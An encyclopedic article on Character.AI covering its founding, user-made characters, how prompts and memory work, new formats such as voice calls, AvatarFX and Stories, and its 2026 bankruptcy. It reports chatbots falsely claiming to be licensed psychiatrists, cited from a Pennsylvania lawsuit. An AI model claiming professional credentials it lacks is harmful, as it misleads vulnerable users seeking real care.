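# Character.AI: user-created characters, role-play and product design

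## What Character.AI is, how the company described it and which characters users made

Character.AI is an online service where people chat with characters such as anime heroes, pop stars, schoolyard bullies and therapists. Users write most of these characters, and a language model generates the replies. Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, two engineers who had built chatbots at Google, founded the company in November 2021 and opened a test version to the public on 16 September 2022. In October 2024 the service had more than 20 million monthly users. Two years later the company filed for bankruptcy.

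On Character.AI, a character is a chatbot with a name, an opening message called the greeting, and often further written instructions. The user who writes a character is its creator and may publish it for others. The character's replies come from a language model, a program that has learned from a very large body of text to write a reply by predicting one word after another. The user reads the greeting first, and it influences the model's replies. In the greeting for "Alice the Bully", for instance, Alice has just bumped into the user on purpose and wants them out of the way. The model then predicts how Alice would answer what the user types.

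### The company

De Freitas had started the Google project that became LaMDA, a language model for open conversation. In an April 2023 episode of the podcast No Priors, *Your AI Friends Have Awoken, with Noam Shazeer*, Shazeer said that De Freitas began it in the fifth of the working week that Google let engineers spend on their own ideas, and asked colleagues for their unused computing time. Shazeer, one of the inventors of the transformer (the network design behind nearly all current language models), joined later. The chatbot became a sensation inside Google, but the company did not release it. Shazeer said in an interview, *Universally Accessible Intelligence* (Shazeer and Wang, 2023), that there was "too much brand risk in large companies to ever launch anything fun". According to Contrary Research, the two left in late 2021 even though Google's chief executive personally asked them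 to stay.

Character.AI released mobile apps in May 2023, and people downloaded them 1.7 million times in the first week. Chatting was free, but a $9.99 monthly subscription gave users faster replies and let them skip the waiting rooms that appeared when the site was busy. Investors had put in $150 million that March, valuing the company at about $1 billion.

Cai (2024) reported in *Google hires top talent from startup Character.AI, signs licensing deal* that in August 2024 Google took a non-exclusive licence to the company's language models and rehired its two founders. In a statement that day, quoted in part by Willison (2024), the company said its original goal had been "personalized superintelligence", which meant training its own models from scratch. It would now make more use of other firms' models and put its effort into adapting them and into new product features. From then on, the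 company differed from others mostly in its characters and the product around them.

The figure of 20 million monthly users dates from this period. *A Large-Scale Analysis of Public-Facing, Community-Built Chatbots on Character.AI* (Lee and Joseph, 2025) cites the New York Times for it, and also reports an estimate by the traffic-measurement firm Similarweb that more than half of the users were 24 or younger.

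### How the company described its product

Early on, the founders declined to say what the product was for. Shazeer said on the No Priors podcast that the aim was to "let users decide what they think it's good for". He argued for offering many characters instead of one assistant because a company that presents a single persona to the whole world has to make it consistent and inoffensive, which makes it boring. If users invent the personas, none of them has to please everybody. He had already seen people use the site for text adventures and for talking to game characters and public figures. Others came because they were lonely or troubled, and some told fellow users that a video game character was now their therapist. Shazeer called the use of the technology for emotional support and relationships "just terrific".

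Companionship was part of the company's pitch from the first weeks. In October 2022, Shazeer spoke of "millions of people who are feeling isolated or lonely" in a Washington Post story that also ran in The Spokesman-Review as *‘Chat’ with Musk, Trump or Xi*. The following summer, he joked to reporters that the company would not replace Google but would "replace your mom" (Fortune, 2023).

By September 2023 he was also describing the product as entertainment, and he was frank about why the category suited the company. A chatbot doctor would be slow to launch because it must not give false information, he told Shazeer and Wang's audience, whereas "friends you can do really fast. It's just entertainment, it makes things up." He asked what standard anyone holds a comic book to. The comparison is weaker than it sounds. In his previous answer Shazeer had spoken of billions of lonely people and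 of a massive unmet need that the product could meet, and nobody expects a comic book to do that. (Both interviews were friendly ones. Andreessen Horowitz, which published the second, had led the company's funding round, and a host of No Priors had invested too.)

The company's advertising claimed more for its chatbots than its founder did. *Character AI* (2023), its listing in Apple's App Store, opened with "Meet AIs that feel alive", and in the next line the company promised chatbots that "hear you, understand you, and remember you". That same year, Shazeer said of their memory that "your lifelong friend remembers what happened for the last half hour". Near the bottom of the listing, the company asked readers to remember that everything characters say is made up.

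That last sentence was the standard notice, which had appeared at the top of every chat since the test version, along with an "AI" label on each character's name. De Freitas compared it to a film's notice that its story draws on real events, since the audience then knows to expect departures from the truth and can enjoy itself. Shazeer thought that presenting the chatbots as characters shielded users from some of the risks. But he and De Freitas had co-authored Google's paper on LaMDA, which warned that people tend to treat such systems as human even when they know they are talking to a machine.

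In December 2024 the company replaced the notice with one that began "This is an A.I. chatbot and not a real person" and told users to treat everything it said as fiction, according to the news report *Character.AI has retrained its chatbots to stop chatting up teens*. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to companies' terms, found the same wording in Character.AI's terms of service. The new notice addressed whether statements were true, as the old one had, but also what the user was talking to, which is closer to the problem the LaMDA paper raised. The change came two years after the launch and two months after a mother sued the company over her son's death.

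By 2025 the company said on its "about" page that its purpose was to "empower people to connect, learn, and tell stories through interactive entertainment" (quoted by Lee and Joseph). It was still describing its business as entertainment in its October 2026 bankruptcy filing, where it blamed the cost of developing "AI entertainment". The company had promoted both friendship and entertainment since its first year, so this was more a change of emphasis than of product.

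### What users made

The best evidence on the characters comes from Lee and Joseph of the University at Buffalo. Between July 2024 and January 2025, they used a program to collect data on users whose characters appeared on the site's front page, then on everyone those users followed, and so on. It gathered about 1.27 million users and just over 3 million character pages, with at most five per creator. They studied the characters' greetings because nearly every character has one, while only 4% had a definition, the long optional field for backstory and behaviour. After removing non-English greetings and those of 50 letters or fewer, many of which contained little more than a hello, they had 2,135,118 greetings.

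Researchers measured how many characters came from a fandom (an existing fictional world or public figure, with its fans). They used software to pick out the names in each greeting and group those that tended to occur together. Three language models then matched names to fandoms, and one of the researchers checked the result. By the loose measure, which requires only one matching name, 53.8% of characters belonged to a fandom. By the strict measure, which requires a full name or at least two names from the same fandom, 25.5% did.

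Lee and Joseph warn that the loose figure may be too high, but their own check suggests it may be too low. Human readers looked at 150 greetings, 30 from each of five groups. They agreed that every greeting in the groups with stronger evidence came from a fandom, as did 65% of those with just one single-word name. They also found a fandom behind half of the greetings in which the software had matched no name. If those rates held for the whole collection, about two thirds of characters would come from fandoms. This estimate is rough because the groups were small, but it suggests that the strict measure gives a minimum.

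Around 48,000 characters, 1.6% of the total, drew more than 80% of all interactions, and the median character had one "like". The most-used character was Scaramouche, a villain from the video game *Genshin Impact*, with 457 million interactions. Alice the Bully, who is not from any fandom, had 259 million. "Psychologist", a character that greets users by asking what brings them here today, had 197 million. Six of the top ten came from anime or video games, and the other four were stock figures or scenarios. Animated series accounted for 39% of interactions with fandom characters, and video games for 17%.

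Characters based on real people accounted for 2.2 billion interactions, about a tenth of the fandom total. Nearly two thirds of those were with members of K-pop bands. Most of the rest were with internet celebrities, and a little over a tenth were with athletes.

Writers disagree about what these counts measure. Lee and Joseph call them "unique chats", while Fortune reported the same kind of figure in 2023 as messages: 36 million sent to Mario and nearly 133 million to another *Genshin Impact* character. The difference matters because one chat can run to hundreds of messages. Messages seem more likely, since 457 million separate chats with Scaramouche would come to about 23 for every person who used the site in a month. That isn't conclusive, because more people than that used the site over its lifetime. In either case, the counts measure activity and don't directly show how many people were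 involved.

Lee and Joseph also masked the names in the greetings and sorted them by plot. Romance was very common. The most popular plot was the shy school crush, and another large group had the user living with a boyfriend or husband who might be kind, jealous, cold or abusive. Other greetings involved arranged marriages to mafia bosses. Some cast the user as a transgender person coming out, or as someone with autism whom a partner comforts through a meltdown. In others, a character catches the user self-harming and comforts them. Human readers agreed with the software's choice of plot 69% of the time, so the ranking is more reliable than the exact percentages.

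The user was often the weaker character in these scenes. Two graduate students who did not know the study's purpose each read 300 greetings. They judged the user less powerful than the other characters in 42.8% of cases and more powerful in 16.8%. They judged the user more feminine in 33.3% and less feminine in 9.7%, with the rest even or unclear.

Some creators published characters that served as announcements, with greetings that invited requests or advertised the creator's accounts on other sites. The ten most-followed creators had between 135,000 and 350,000 followers each, and Lee and Joseph conclude that creators had no better way to address their followers than to create another chatbot.

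The sample leaves out private characters and probably over-represents popular and active creators. A software bug also lost more than 190,000 pages with long greetings. More importantly, a greeting shows how a scene opens but not what users did with it. Lee and Joseph consider most of what they saw to be fairly harmless fan fiction of a kind that other sites have carried for years. That is a fair description of the greetings, but their data cannot show whether it is also true of the conversations.

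### Borrowed identities

Anyone can create a character on the site by typing a name and a greeting, and can model it on a studio's heroine or a dead teenager, or present it as a psychiatrist, without asking permission. The company mostly dealt with such characters after users had made them. In October 2022, a reporter asked Shazeer about a Hitler character that had already disappeared, and he said the company was working on restrictions. He added that alarming characters can be useful, since a trainee therapist might want to practise with a chatbot that acts suicidal.

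Owners of fictional characters complained about their use. In September 2025 Disney sent the company a letter demanding that it stop using Disney's characters, and the company took them down. Mr. Daps (2026), in *Character.AI Files for Bankruptcy, and Disney Lines Up to Purchase*, counts the dispute among the legal battles that came before the bankruptcy. Removal on request can satisfy an owner with lawyers and a list of its characters, but it does little about the general pattern, since at least a quarter of the characters in Lee and Joseph's collection came from fandoms. By the time of the bankruptcy Disney had hired 66 of the company's 86 employees, according to Stenlund (2026), in *Disney tog 66 av 86 anställda*, and it offered $20 million for a licence to the chatbot technology, without the platform or the users' chat histories. State attorneys general objected that the sale process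 favoured Disney over other buyers, but the judge let it go ahead.

Users made characters of private people who had died. In October 2024 the father of Jennifer Ann Crecente, whose ex-boyfriend had murdered her in 2006, found that someone had made a character of her. The company deleted it after he complained. It also removed characters of two dead British teenagers, Brianna Ghey and Molly Russell, after a newspaper drew attention to them. In March 2025 lawyers for the mother of Sewell Setzer III, the 14-year-old whose death had led to the October 2024 lawsuit, found several characters that used his photograph and imitated his personality. One offered calls in his voice. A lawyer for the family told Fortune (2025) that the company had acknowledged a breach of its terms of service and was taking the characters down.

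In all of these cases the company removed the character only after a relative, a lawyer or a journalist had found it. The company did take one step without waiting for a complaint. Futurism's *Waking Up the Moderators* found that accounts registered to 14-, 16- and 17-year-olds could not open characters of real people such as Jeff Bezos or Billie Eilish, though an adult account could. This gave young users some protection, although a child could give a false age, but it did not protect the people being imitated.

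From December 2024, Character.AI put an extra warning on any character with a word like "therapist" or "doctor" in its description, saying that the character could not give professional advice. A reporter found the warning on a character called "Therapist", whose tagline still read "I'm a licensed CBT therapist" (CBT is cognitive behavioural therapy). In June 2025 the Consumer Federation of America (2025) and more than twenty other organisations filed a complaint about mental-health chatbots on Character.AI and on Meta's rival service.

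Pennsylvania's Department of State and its Board of Medicine sued the company in May 2026, accusing it of presenting characters as licensed medical professionals, including psychiatrists, in breach of the state's Medical Practice Act. In one conversation quoted in the suit, a character claimed to be registered with Britain's General Medical Council and licensed to practise in Pennsylvania. Such claims are harder to police than taglines. A company can search character descriptions for the word "doctor", but a language model playing a doctor may claim to have a licence when a user asks about one, even if the character's creator never mentioned it.

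### The platform in December 2026

On 12 October 2026 the company filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy, which let it keep the service running while a court supervised a sale. It cited "legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026). On 2 December it announced that Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC had won the auction with a bid of over $32 million for the brand, apps, models and platform (*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, 2026). The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) puts the cash part at $24.7 million and the number of user accounts at 21 million. *Character.AI Sold for $32 Million in Bankruptcy Auction* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the buyer is a three-week-old company owned by a venture fund, Octave Fund I. Adults' accounts, characters and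 chat histories are to move with the platform, but those of under-18s are not. Disney separately won a $20 million licence. As of 6 December the court had approved neither deal, and a hearing was due on 7 and 8 December.

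## How a character is written and how the model plays it

A creator makes a character by filling in a form. Kieserman, Mai and colleagues recorded the form's fields and limits in 2025 while collecting the text of 5.76 million characters (*Caught in a Mafia Romance*, 2026). Creators had to fill in only two of the five text fields, the name and the greeting.

| Field | Limit (characters of text) | Required | What it is for |
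|---|---|---|---|
| Name | 20 | Yes | The character's name in chats and in search |
| Greeting | 4,096 | Yes | The character's first message in a new chat |
| Tagline | 50 | No | A short line that helps users find the character |
| Description | 500 | No | A few sentences about the character |
| Definition | 32,000 | No | Backstory, behaviour and manner of speaking |

A greeting can be about 700 words long and a definition about 5,000. The sample text in the greeting box started a scene in which a neighbour knocks, says his power is out and won't leave.

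Creators could also add a picture, a voice and up to five tags. Characters were public unless the creator made them private or unlisted, and creators could separately hide the definition from other users. They could also let the model vary their greeting for each new chat. In July 2025 the company began letting creators write more than one greeting.

The form is designed for one character per chatbot, but many creators put a whole family or classroom into one. The site screened what they typed for slurs and profanity, though not reliably. Kieserman and colleagues reported a chatbot described as a "pedophile", and it was still on the site several months later.

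Most creators left the longer fields empty. In Lee and Joseph's collection, 33% of characters had a description and 4% had a definition. The figure for definitions may be too low, because a program that reads public pages misses any that creators have hidden. Definitions must still have been uncommon, since even if three out of four creators who wrote one had hidden it, the true share would be only 16%. The share of conversations that involved a definition could be much higher, because the 4% gives a character nobody visits the same weight as a popular one like Scaramouche.

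When a character has only a name and a greeting, the model has to supply nearly everything else from its training. It can do this fairly well for Scaramouche, because its training text very likely included fan wikis and fan fiction about him. For an original character such as Alice the Bully, it can draw only on what her creator wrote and on bullies in school stories, so she will tend to behave like a typical school bully. Creators with an unusual idea have to write more, because the model will fill in whatever they leave out with something ordinary.

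### How the model produces a reply

When a user sends a character a message, the company's software first puts together a prompt, which is all the text the model reads before it writes a reply. *Prompt Design at Character.AI* (James Groeneveld, 2024) listed what could go into one, including the character, the type of chat, details about the user, pinned memories, the user persona (the name and description that users give themselves) and the whole conversation so far. The list also included any experiments the company was running, so two people talking to the same character on the same day may have had different prompts.

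Character.AI was building billions of prompts a day. *Scaling a High-Traffic LLM Chat Application to 30,000 Messages Per Second*, ZenML's summary of a talk by one of the company's engineers, reports that three separate parts of the system had once added their own pieces to each prompt, and that engineers could hardly change anything without causing bugs. The company replaced this arrangement with a tool that fills in a single template, and in 2024 it publicly released a version called Prompt Poet.

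The PyPI page where programmers can download *Prompt Poet* has a sample prompt for a character also called Alice. The prompt opens with the date, her name, a title and the description. The definition comes next, with a "narrator" as the speaker of each line, followed by the user persona under the user's name. A message the user has pinned follows, and then the conversation in order, with the pinned message included again in its original place. The prompt ends with Alice's name and a colon. The most likely continuation of a script that stops there is something Alice would say, so the model writes that.

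In this layout, the greeting is the first message of the conversation rather than a separate section, and the model continues from it as it would from any other message.

According to the engineer, the service was producing more than 30,000 messages a second. A typical reply took about 12.5 seconds to finish, and the first words appeared after about five.

Filters also check the conversation. Users know them well enough that one creator wrote a character who was "The filter of Character AI", but the company has published few details of how they work. *Character.AI's Kaiju* (Ellis, 2025), a summary of a company post about its own models, mentions an optional component that rates the safety of incoming text. That would cover what the user types, but it doesn't explain how the company checks the character's reply.

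### Why characters forget

A language model can take in only a limited number of tokens (words or pieces of words) at once. This limit is its context window. A long role-play eventually exceeds it, and the software has to leave out some of the text.

Prompt Poet lets programmers mark which parts of a prompt it may cut, and in what order. It never cuts an unmarked part, and it stops with an error if the unmarked parts alone exceed the limit. According to ZenML, Character.AI protected definitions this way. Chat messages were not protected, and the tool's documentation shows the oldest being cut first.

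Dropping old messages matters most for characters whose creators wrote little. The greeting is the oldest message, so if the live service followed the published examples, it was dropped first. In a long chat with a character that had no description or definition, only the name and perhaps a tagline then remained of the creator's work, and the model mostly imitated its own earlier replies.

To save computing, Character.AI removed more old text than it needed to when making room for a new message. A model's calculations for each token in a prompt depend only on that token and the text before it. The server can therefore store the results and, if the next prompt begins with the same text, reuse them and calculate only what is new. According to AINews, the company's system looked for the longest stored beginning that matched the new prompt. Srivastava and Modi, who describe how the hosting company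 DigitalOcean served Character.AI's models, add that the system kept each user in a persistent session to make a match more likely.

About 95% of the computation for a reply came from storage. Without that, the engineer said, "we would be bankrupt like tomorrow".

However, the match ends at the first difference between the two prompts, so if the software removes an old message, the model has to recalculate everything after it. Larger cuts make this happen less often. Suppose every message is 100 tokens long and the window is full. If the software cuts 100 tokens at a time, it has to cut at every new message and loses most of the stored results each time. If it cuts 1,000 tokens, it removes ten old messages at once and needs to cut only once every ten messages. Between cuts, the beginning of the prompt stays the same and the stored results remain useful. The drawback is that just after a cut,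 the model is missing nine messages that would have fitted.

A later version of the documentation, which the security firm Socket reproduces, has an example with a limit of 128,000 tokens and a cut of 4,000, about 3%. These are sample settings for other programmers, and Character.AI may have used different ones.

Reusing stored work also caused a bug. After engineers rewrote part of the serving software, new models that should have been much better than the old ones did no better in tests with users, and sometimes did worse. The engineers took three months to find the cause, which they fixed with three lines of code. The software had left users' messages out of its index of stored results, so the model was in effect continuing a conversation in which only the character had spoken. Its replies were still coherent enough to pass every automatic test.

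### How much the creator controls

Kieserman and colleagues tested whether the model receives every field of the form. They made 90 copies of one character, changing only the age. In each of the first 40, they wrote "I'm 21 years old" in a single field, using the tagline, description, greeting and definition for ten copies each. When asked how old they were, 39 copies gave the right age and one refused to answer. All four fields therefore reach the model, including the tagline, which seems to be there only to help people find the character.

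They gave the other 50 copies conflicting ages, such as 21 in one field and 61 in another. Some combinations suggested an order of priority, but no field consistently overrode the others. Copies with more conflicting ages were more likely to give an age that was in none of the fields. One chat quickly took on intimate undertones, with the character replying "I no old for you."

A creator can't count on the definition to override the greeting, or vice versa. This is probably because all the fields end up as text in one long script, and the model writes a line that seems to fit the whole script. When the script already gives three or four ages for the same person, another wrong age may seem to fit about as well.

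The test covered only one fact, the character's age, and did not measure whether the character still gives the right age after several hundred messages. It also did not cover instructions about temperament or style, which are harder to check than a number. Still, if creators cannot settle a character's age by putting it in the right field, they probably cannot settle its personality that way either, and they do better to keep all the fields consistent.

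Creators worked out much of this by trial and error and shared tips with one another. In June 2026 the company published a guide with examples and best practices, as Bishop (2026) reported in *Character.ai Launches New Tools to Empower AI Content Creators*.

### What users can change during a chat

A user who dislikes a reply can ask for another one, edit it or rate it. The first two have an immediate effect. When the user asks for another reply, the model starts again from the same prompt, but it can produce something different because it chooses words partly by chance. The reply the user keeps, edited or not, becomes part of the prompt for later replies until it drops out of the context window. If a user keeps trimming a character's speeches to one line, the model has a growing set of one-line replies to imitate.

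Ratings work more slowly and less directly. Ellis lists reinforcement learning from user feedback, which adjusts a model to produce more of what people rated well, as a step in training the company's models. ZenML also mentions a team that tuned models on preferences collected from the product. Both accounts concern models that many characters share.

Many users believe that ratings also teach the character they are talking to, and some creators consider this "training" as important as the definition. The company itself told creators that star ratings would slowly influence a character's responses. But neither account of the training mentions anything that the system learns for one character alone. A character may seem to learn during a long chat, but it would seem the same if the model were only imitating the replies the user had kept.

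Some creators also believe that the model reads only the first 3,200 characters of a definition, a tenth of the limit. In 2025 users were still asking for "longer definitions actually being recognized", according to the RoboRhythms blog post *Character AI Adds Chat Memories*. The test with 90 copies did not vary the length of the definition, so it cannot show whether this belief is correct.

Pinning is the most direct remedy for forgetting. In the sample prompt, the pinned message appears ahead of the conversation, where it can remain after the original has dropped out. In May 2025 the company also gave all users "chat memories", a box for key facts about the character or the user persona. *Character.AI Enhances User Experience with Chat Memories Feature* (Wang, 2025) noted that it did not guarantee perfect recall. Users complained online, including to RoboRhythms, that the box's limit of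 400 characters of text was too short and that the contents disappeared when they branched into a new chat.

A year later the company introduced Story Memory, which let users add backstory and rules or pin a message by pressing on it. In a post reproduced on the site traeai, the company now promised "Characters that never forget", which was an overstatement. A note puts a fact in the prompt, but the model can still get the fact wrong if the rest of the prompt contradicts the note, as it did with the ages.

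### Lorebook and the newer models

Notes of this kind use up space in every prompt, even when they're irrelevant to the scene. Lorebook, a tool for building fictional worlds, avoids this by bringing up a piece of background when someone mentions its keyword in the chat, according to another company post on traeai. A kingdom's history, for example, can stay out of the prompt until someone mentions the kingdom. The company's chief executive, Karandeep Anand, announced on 14 April 2026 that Lorebook was coming, and RoboRhythms' *Character AI Lorebook and PipSqueak 2 Update* (2026) called it the platform's most-requested feature. It had launched by May, when Blockchain.News reported that the company hoped to connect it with the memory tools.

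The company was also changing the models themselves. Its in-house models included the Kaiju family, which it built to be cheap to run, with versions of 13, 34 and 110 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). One technique, multi-query attention, cut the memory needed for stored calculations to a fifth. This technique can lower a model's scores on tests of general ability, but the company judged the saving worthwhile after finding that it did little harm to engagement.

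In 2025 Character.AI moved towards building on open-source models, according to AI Engineer's *Conversational AI and interactive entertainment*. DigitalOcean tuned its servers to run one of these models, Qwen3-235B from the Chinese firm Alibaba, for Character.AI.

Users choose a model from a menu of "chat styles". On 28 April 2026 the company made a style called PipSqueak 2 the default for free accounts, withdrew several older ones at once and moved existing chats to the new one. The company promised more consistent characters and better memory. PiunikaWeb (2026) reported that users complained of repetitive replies, overdramatic descriptions and characters that merely paraphrased what they had typed. One critical post on Reddit got more than a thousand upvotes, and 404 Media found hundreds of posts complaining that the service had become useless.

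Angry posts are a poor measure of a model's quality, since satisfied users have less reason to post. But they do suggest that creators had limited control, since a character's manner could change overnight without its creator editing it.

The company introduced its next model more gently. On 28 September 2026, two weeks before it filed for bankruptcy, it made PipSqueak 3 the default for new chats but left existing chats on the style the user had chosen. It said in *introducing PipSqueak 3, ShortSqueak, and (c.ai) lite* (2026) that the new model was "noticeably smarter" than PipSqueak 2 and kept better track of the chat. It also released ShortSqueak, a style with brief, casual replies for users who missed the feel of the early models and did not want "five-paragraph monologues" in answer to a "hey". Creators could still ask for short replies in a character's definition, but users could now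 select them from a menu.

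## Group chats, voice calls, video and interactive Stories

For its first year, Character.AI offered only written conversations between one user and one character. From October 2023, the company added formats in which several people could take part, or characters spoke aloud or appeared on video. Besides talking with characters, users could now direct them, simply watch them, or publish what the characters did.

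### Group chat

Character.AI began rolling out group chat to subscribers on 11 October 2023. Stealth Optional's *Character AI group chat* explains that subscribers tapped a plus sign in the mobile app, added characters and invited other people. Subscribers could add public or unlisted characters but not private ones. The company wanted subscribers' feedback before it opened the feature to everyone, according to Coinspeaker's *Character.AI Launches Group Chat for Users to Converse with Multiple AI Companions* (2023).

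Group chat probably required little change to the model, which was already continuing a script, and a script can have any number of speakers. But the software needed a way to decide who should speak next, which is obvious with only two speakers.

*Character AI Unveils Generative AI Group Chat* lists several uses the company suggested. A book club could invite a chatbot of the author, friends could play a text adventure with AI sidekicks, or users could put several historical figures in a room to talk about their lives. The company later built a separate format for this last use, in which the user mostly listens.

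Group chat also lets everyone present read the same character replies and object to them or laugh at them. In an ordinary chat, other users see a character's replies only if someone shares them.

### Voice calls

In March 2024 the company released Character Voice, a set of free tools that let characters speak their replies, though users still had to type. In June 2024 it added Character Calls, a free feature that let users talk to a character as if on the phone.

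Users started a call by tapping a button in the chat window and could speak in any of seven languages, including English, Spanish, Korean and Japanese. They could also tap to interrupt the character while it was talking or to go back to typing, according to Discoveries' *Character.ai lets you talk to your favorite (synthetic) people on the phone*.

Voice services of this period usually used speech recognition to turn the user's words into text, a language model to write a reply, and a speech program to read it aloud. Character Calls probably worked this way too, since users could switch between talking and typing in one chat. If so, the model received the user's words but not their tone of voice, so saying "I'm fine" while crying would have produced the same input as typing it.

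Users could choose from more than a million user-made voices, according to GamesBeat's *Character.ai lets users voice chat with real or fictional AI-powered Characters*. Digital Trends reported that they could also make their own by uploading a clear 10-to-15-second recording. Anyone who has appeared in an online video has probably left a recording that long, which helps explain how someone could make a character of Sewell Setzer III that offered calls in the dead boy's voice.

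The company said that more than 3 million people had made over 20 million calls during the early rollout, according to a report on the launch carried by WDEZ. That is about seven calls per person, and the number of callers equaled roughly 15% of the service's monthly users that autumn. The figures don't show how long the calls lasted or whether people kept making them after the novelty wore off.

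In January 2025 the company also tested two word games: Speakeasy, in which the user coaxes a character into saying a particular word, and War of Words, a verbal duel with a character.

### AvatarFX

In April 2025 the company announced AvatarFX, a model that turns a still picture into a video of someone talking or singing. The user supplies the picture, chooses a voice and types what the character should say. The Decoder's *Character.AI moves toward social networking with animated AI avatars* reports that users can upload a soundtrack instead of typing. The model generates movement of the face, hands and body to match the sound. In its announcement, which C# Corner's *CharacterAI Launches AvatarFX AI Video Model for Lifelike Chatbots* appears to reprint, the company said the model could also handle long videos and more than one speaker.

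With AvatarFX, the user writes the character's lines and the model performs them, whereas in a chat the model makes up what the character says. The user already knows what the character will say, and is directing it more than talking with it.

AvatarFX spent about a month in closed beta. The company began offering it to subscribers in May and to everyone in early June, with a limit of five videos a day. At first it worked only on the website.

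The obvious danger was that people would use the video generator to show real people saying things they never said. The demonstration footage was convincing enough that one of TechCrunch's first thoughts was of deepfakes, including fakes of people users know personally, according to ETCentric's *Character.AI Introduces New Video Generator in Closed Beta*. TechRadar's *Character.AI's newest feature can bring a picture to uncanny life* described the safeguards. The company banned videos based on pictures of children or public figures. Its software altered the faces in uploaded pictures so they were not exact likenesses, and checked scripts for unsuitable content. Every video had a watermark, and the company said it would apply a "one-strike" policy to rule-breakers.

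The Decoder reported that by the June release the company was blocking photos of real people, which is stricter than altering them. Private people are harder to protect with either method, because software can compare a picture of a film star with known photographs but has nothing to compare with a picture of someone's classmate. To protect private people, it has to refuse or alter every realistic face, including invented ones. The company does not appear to have published any test of how often real faces got through. A watermark is no substitute for these methods, because a humiliating video of a classmate can do harm even when everyone knows it is fake.

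### Scenes, Streams and Feed

Along with the general release of AvatarFX, the company announced several other formats and a page where users could share what they made. C# Corner's *Character.AI Launches Multi-Modal Features to Power the Future of Storytelling* appears to reprint that announcement.

| Format | What the user does | What the system provides | Where it was available in summer 2025 |
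|---|---|---|---|
| Scenes | Puts a character into a storyline | The ready-made storyline and the character's part in it | Mobile app |
| Streams | Picks two characters and a topic, then presses play | The whole conversation | Website and mobile app |
| Animated chats | Picks a passage from an existing chat | An animated version to share | Mobile app, subscribers only |
| Feed | Scrolls, responds to posts or builds on them | A page of shared characters, chats and videos | Mobile app, from 4 August |

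A Scene is similar to an ordinary chat, except that someone else has already set up the situation, much as a creator does in a character's greeting. A greeting belongs to one character, but users could bring their own characters into a Scene. Scenes launched with ready-made storylines, and the company planned to let users write their own later.

In a Stream, the user sets the topic and then watches two characters interact. They might debate whether villains have more fun, or trade insults. The company said that characters would soon generate Streams by themselves.

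Character.AI's social platform, Feed, showed users Streams and AvatarFX videos, chat excerpts, and cards that introduced characters, according to ETCentric's *Character.AI Launches AI-First Social Platform Named ‘Feed’*. Users could "interact, remix and build on" what others had posted, according to PYMNTS's *Character.AI Launches Interactive User Social Feed*. They could also chat with the characters in the excerpts.

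Creators had a clear reason to post, and some had been using greetings as announcements. ETCentric's *Character.AI Goes Wide with AvatarFX, Adds Mobile Features* reported that the company told them they could use AvatarFX to "build dynamic content to attract more followers". They could now also publish conversations that had once been private, so a funny or dramatic reply was more useful to a creator who might post it.

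Character.AI called Feed a "remix playground" and contrasted it with the passive scrolling of other social networks. That description fits the part of Feed where people took a character or scene and did something new with it, but it fits Streams less well, since watching two characters argue is about as passive as watching any other short video.

### Stories

In November 2025 Character.AI launched Stories, a choose-your-own-adventure format, as it ended open-ended chat (free conversation with no fixed plot, choices or end) for users under 18. Anyone could use Stories, but the company aimed it at teenagers (Roth, 2025, *Character.AI launches Stories for teens after banning them from chats*). In a post quoted by Dataconomy, the company described the format as "a guided way to create and explore fiction, in lieu of open-ended chat".

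To start a Story, the user picks two or three characters and a genre, then writes a premise or has the system write one. The system generates an opening, and the user makes a decision at each branch of the plot. Afterwards the user can go back and choose differently to get another outcome, according to Engadget's *Character.ai launches guided Stories format after banning teens from its chatbots*.

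Accounts differ on where the choices in Stories come from. Trend Hunter's *Character.AI Stories Replaces Open Chat for Younger Users* calls them "preset options" that follow a short block of text. TestingCatalog's *Character AI Stories beta introduces genre selection and path selection*, which describes a pre-launch version, reports that the system generated two possible next steps and the user picked one. The second account is more plausible because users could combine any of millions of characters with their own premise, and nobody could have written all those branches in advance. The choices are "preset" only in that users can't write their own.

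In a Story, the system generates the narrative, the dialogue, the pictures and very probably the choices. The earlier version had only one image for the whole Story. The structure is fixed, with a small cast, a menu of genres and a plot that stops for decisions. The user can write freely only in the premise.

In an open-ended chat, Alice the Bully has just bumped into the user on purpose. The user can apologise, shove her back or ask whether something is wrong at home. They can also ignore the scene and tell her about their own terrible day, and the model will still write her reply. The conversation continues for as long as the user keeps typing.

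As a Story, the same scene might begin with the user picking Alice and a shy classmate, choosing "mystery", and writing that Alice knocks the classmate over and a key falls out of her bag. The system writes a short passage and offers two choices, such as giving back the key or hiding it. If the user hides it, Alice searches the corridor in the next passage while the classmate tries to look innocent. The Story ends after a few more choices, and the user can go back and return the key instead. The user can't chat with Alice during the Story, for example about their own day.

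In a Story, the user directs Alice rather than talking to her. This removes much of what made open-ended chat personal, because the user can no longer confide in a character and get an answer. It does less to control what the system writes. The model writes each page as the user reaches it, so keeping the Story suitable for a 14-year-old still depends on the model and the filters. Trend Hunter's claim that the format keeps every storyline "within predetermined limits" better describes a printed adventure book, where an editor has read every page.

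YPulse's *Character.AI shut down open chats for teens* (2025) reported that the company said Stories would not reuse sensitive material from a teenager's old chats, but that safety advocates were unconvinced. TechRadar's *Character.ai launches Stories to keep teens engaged* reported that under-18s also kept access to Feed. They could no longer chat freely with a character, but they could still watch it, share it and put it in a Story.

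### c.ai Series

In July 2026 the company began making its own shows, called c.ai Series. They are microdramas, very short soap operas made for a phone held upright. The format was already popular. ReelShort, a microdrama app, had 38 million downloads in Apple's American App Store in 2025, more than Netflix, according to *Character.AI’s Latest Bet Is Microdramas That Talk Back* (Yildirim, 2026). Microdramas also suited Character.AI's users. Forbidden affairs and mafia bosses are staples of the genre, and users had been writing greetings about mafia bosses for years.

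The first three shows were the anime romance *Last Summer*, the paranormal horror story *The Nighttime Game*, and the survival drama *Eden Fall*. Each had ten episodes of under two minutes, with the last two behind a paywall, according to AInauten's *Character.AI wants a piece of the microdrama pie*. The company used generative AI for most of the animation, but people wrote the scripts and edited the episodes. It said its studio staff had worked for companies such as Nickelodeon and Netflix.

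After an episode, viewers over 18 could chat with the characters in it. They might ask a character why she had lied, or play out a scene the show had skipped. AInauten reported that each episode had its own language model, with information only from what had appeared on screen so far, to avoid spoilers.

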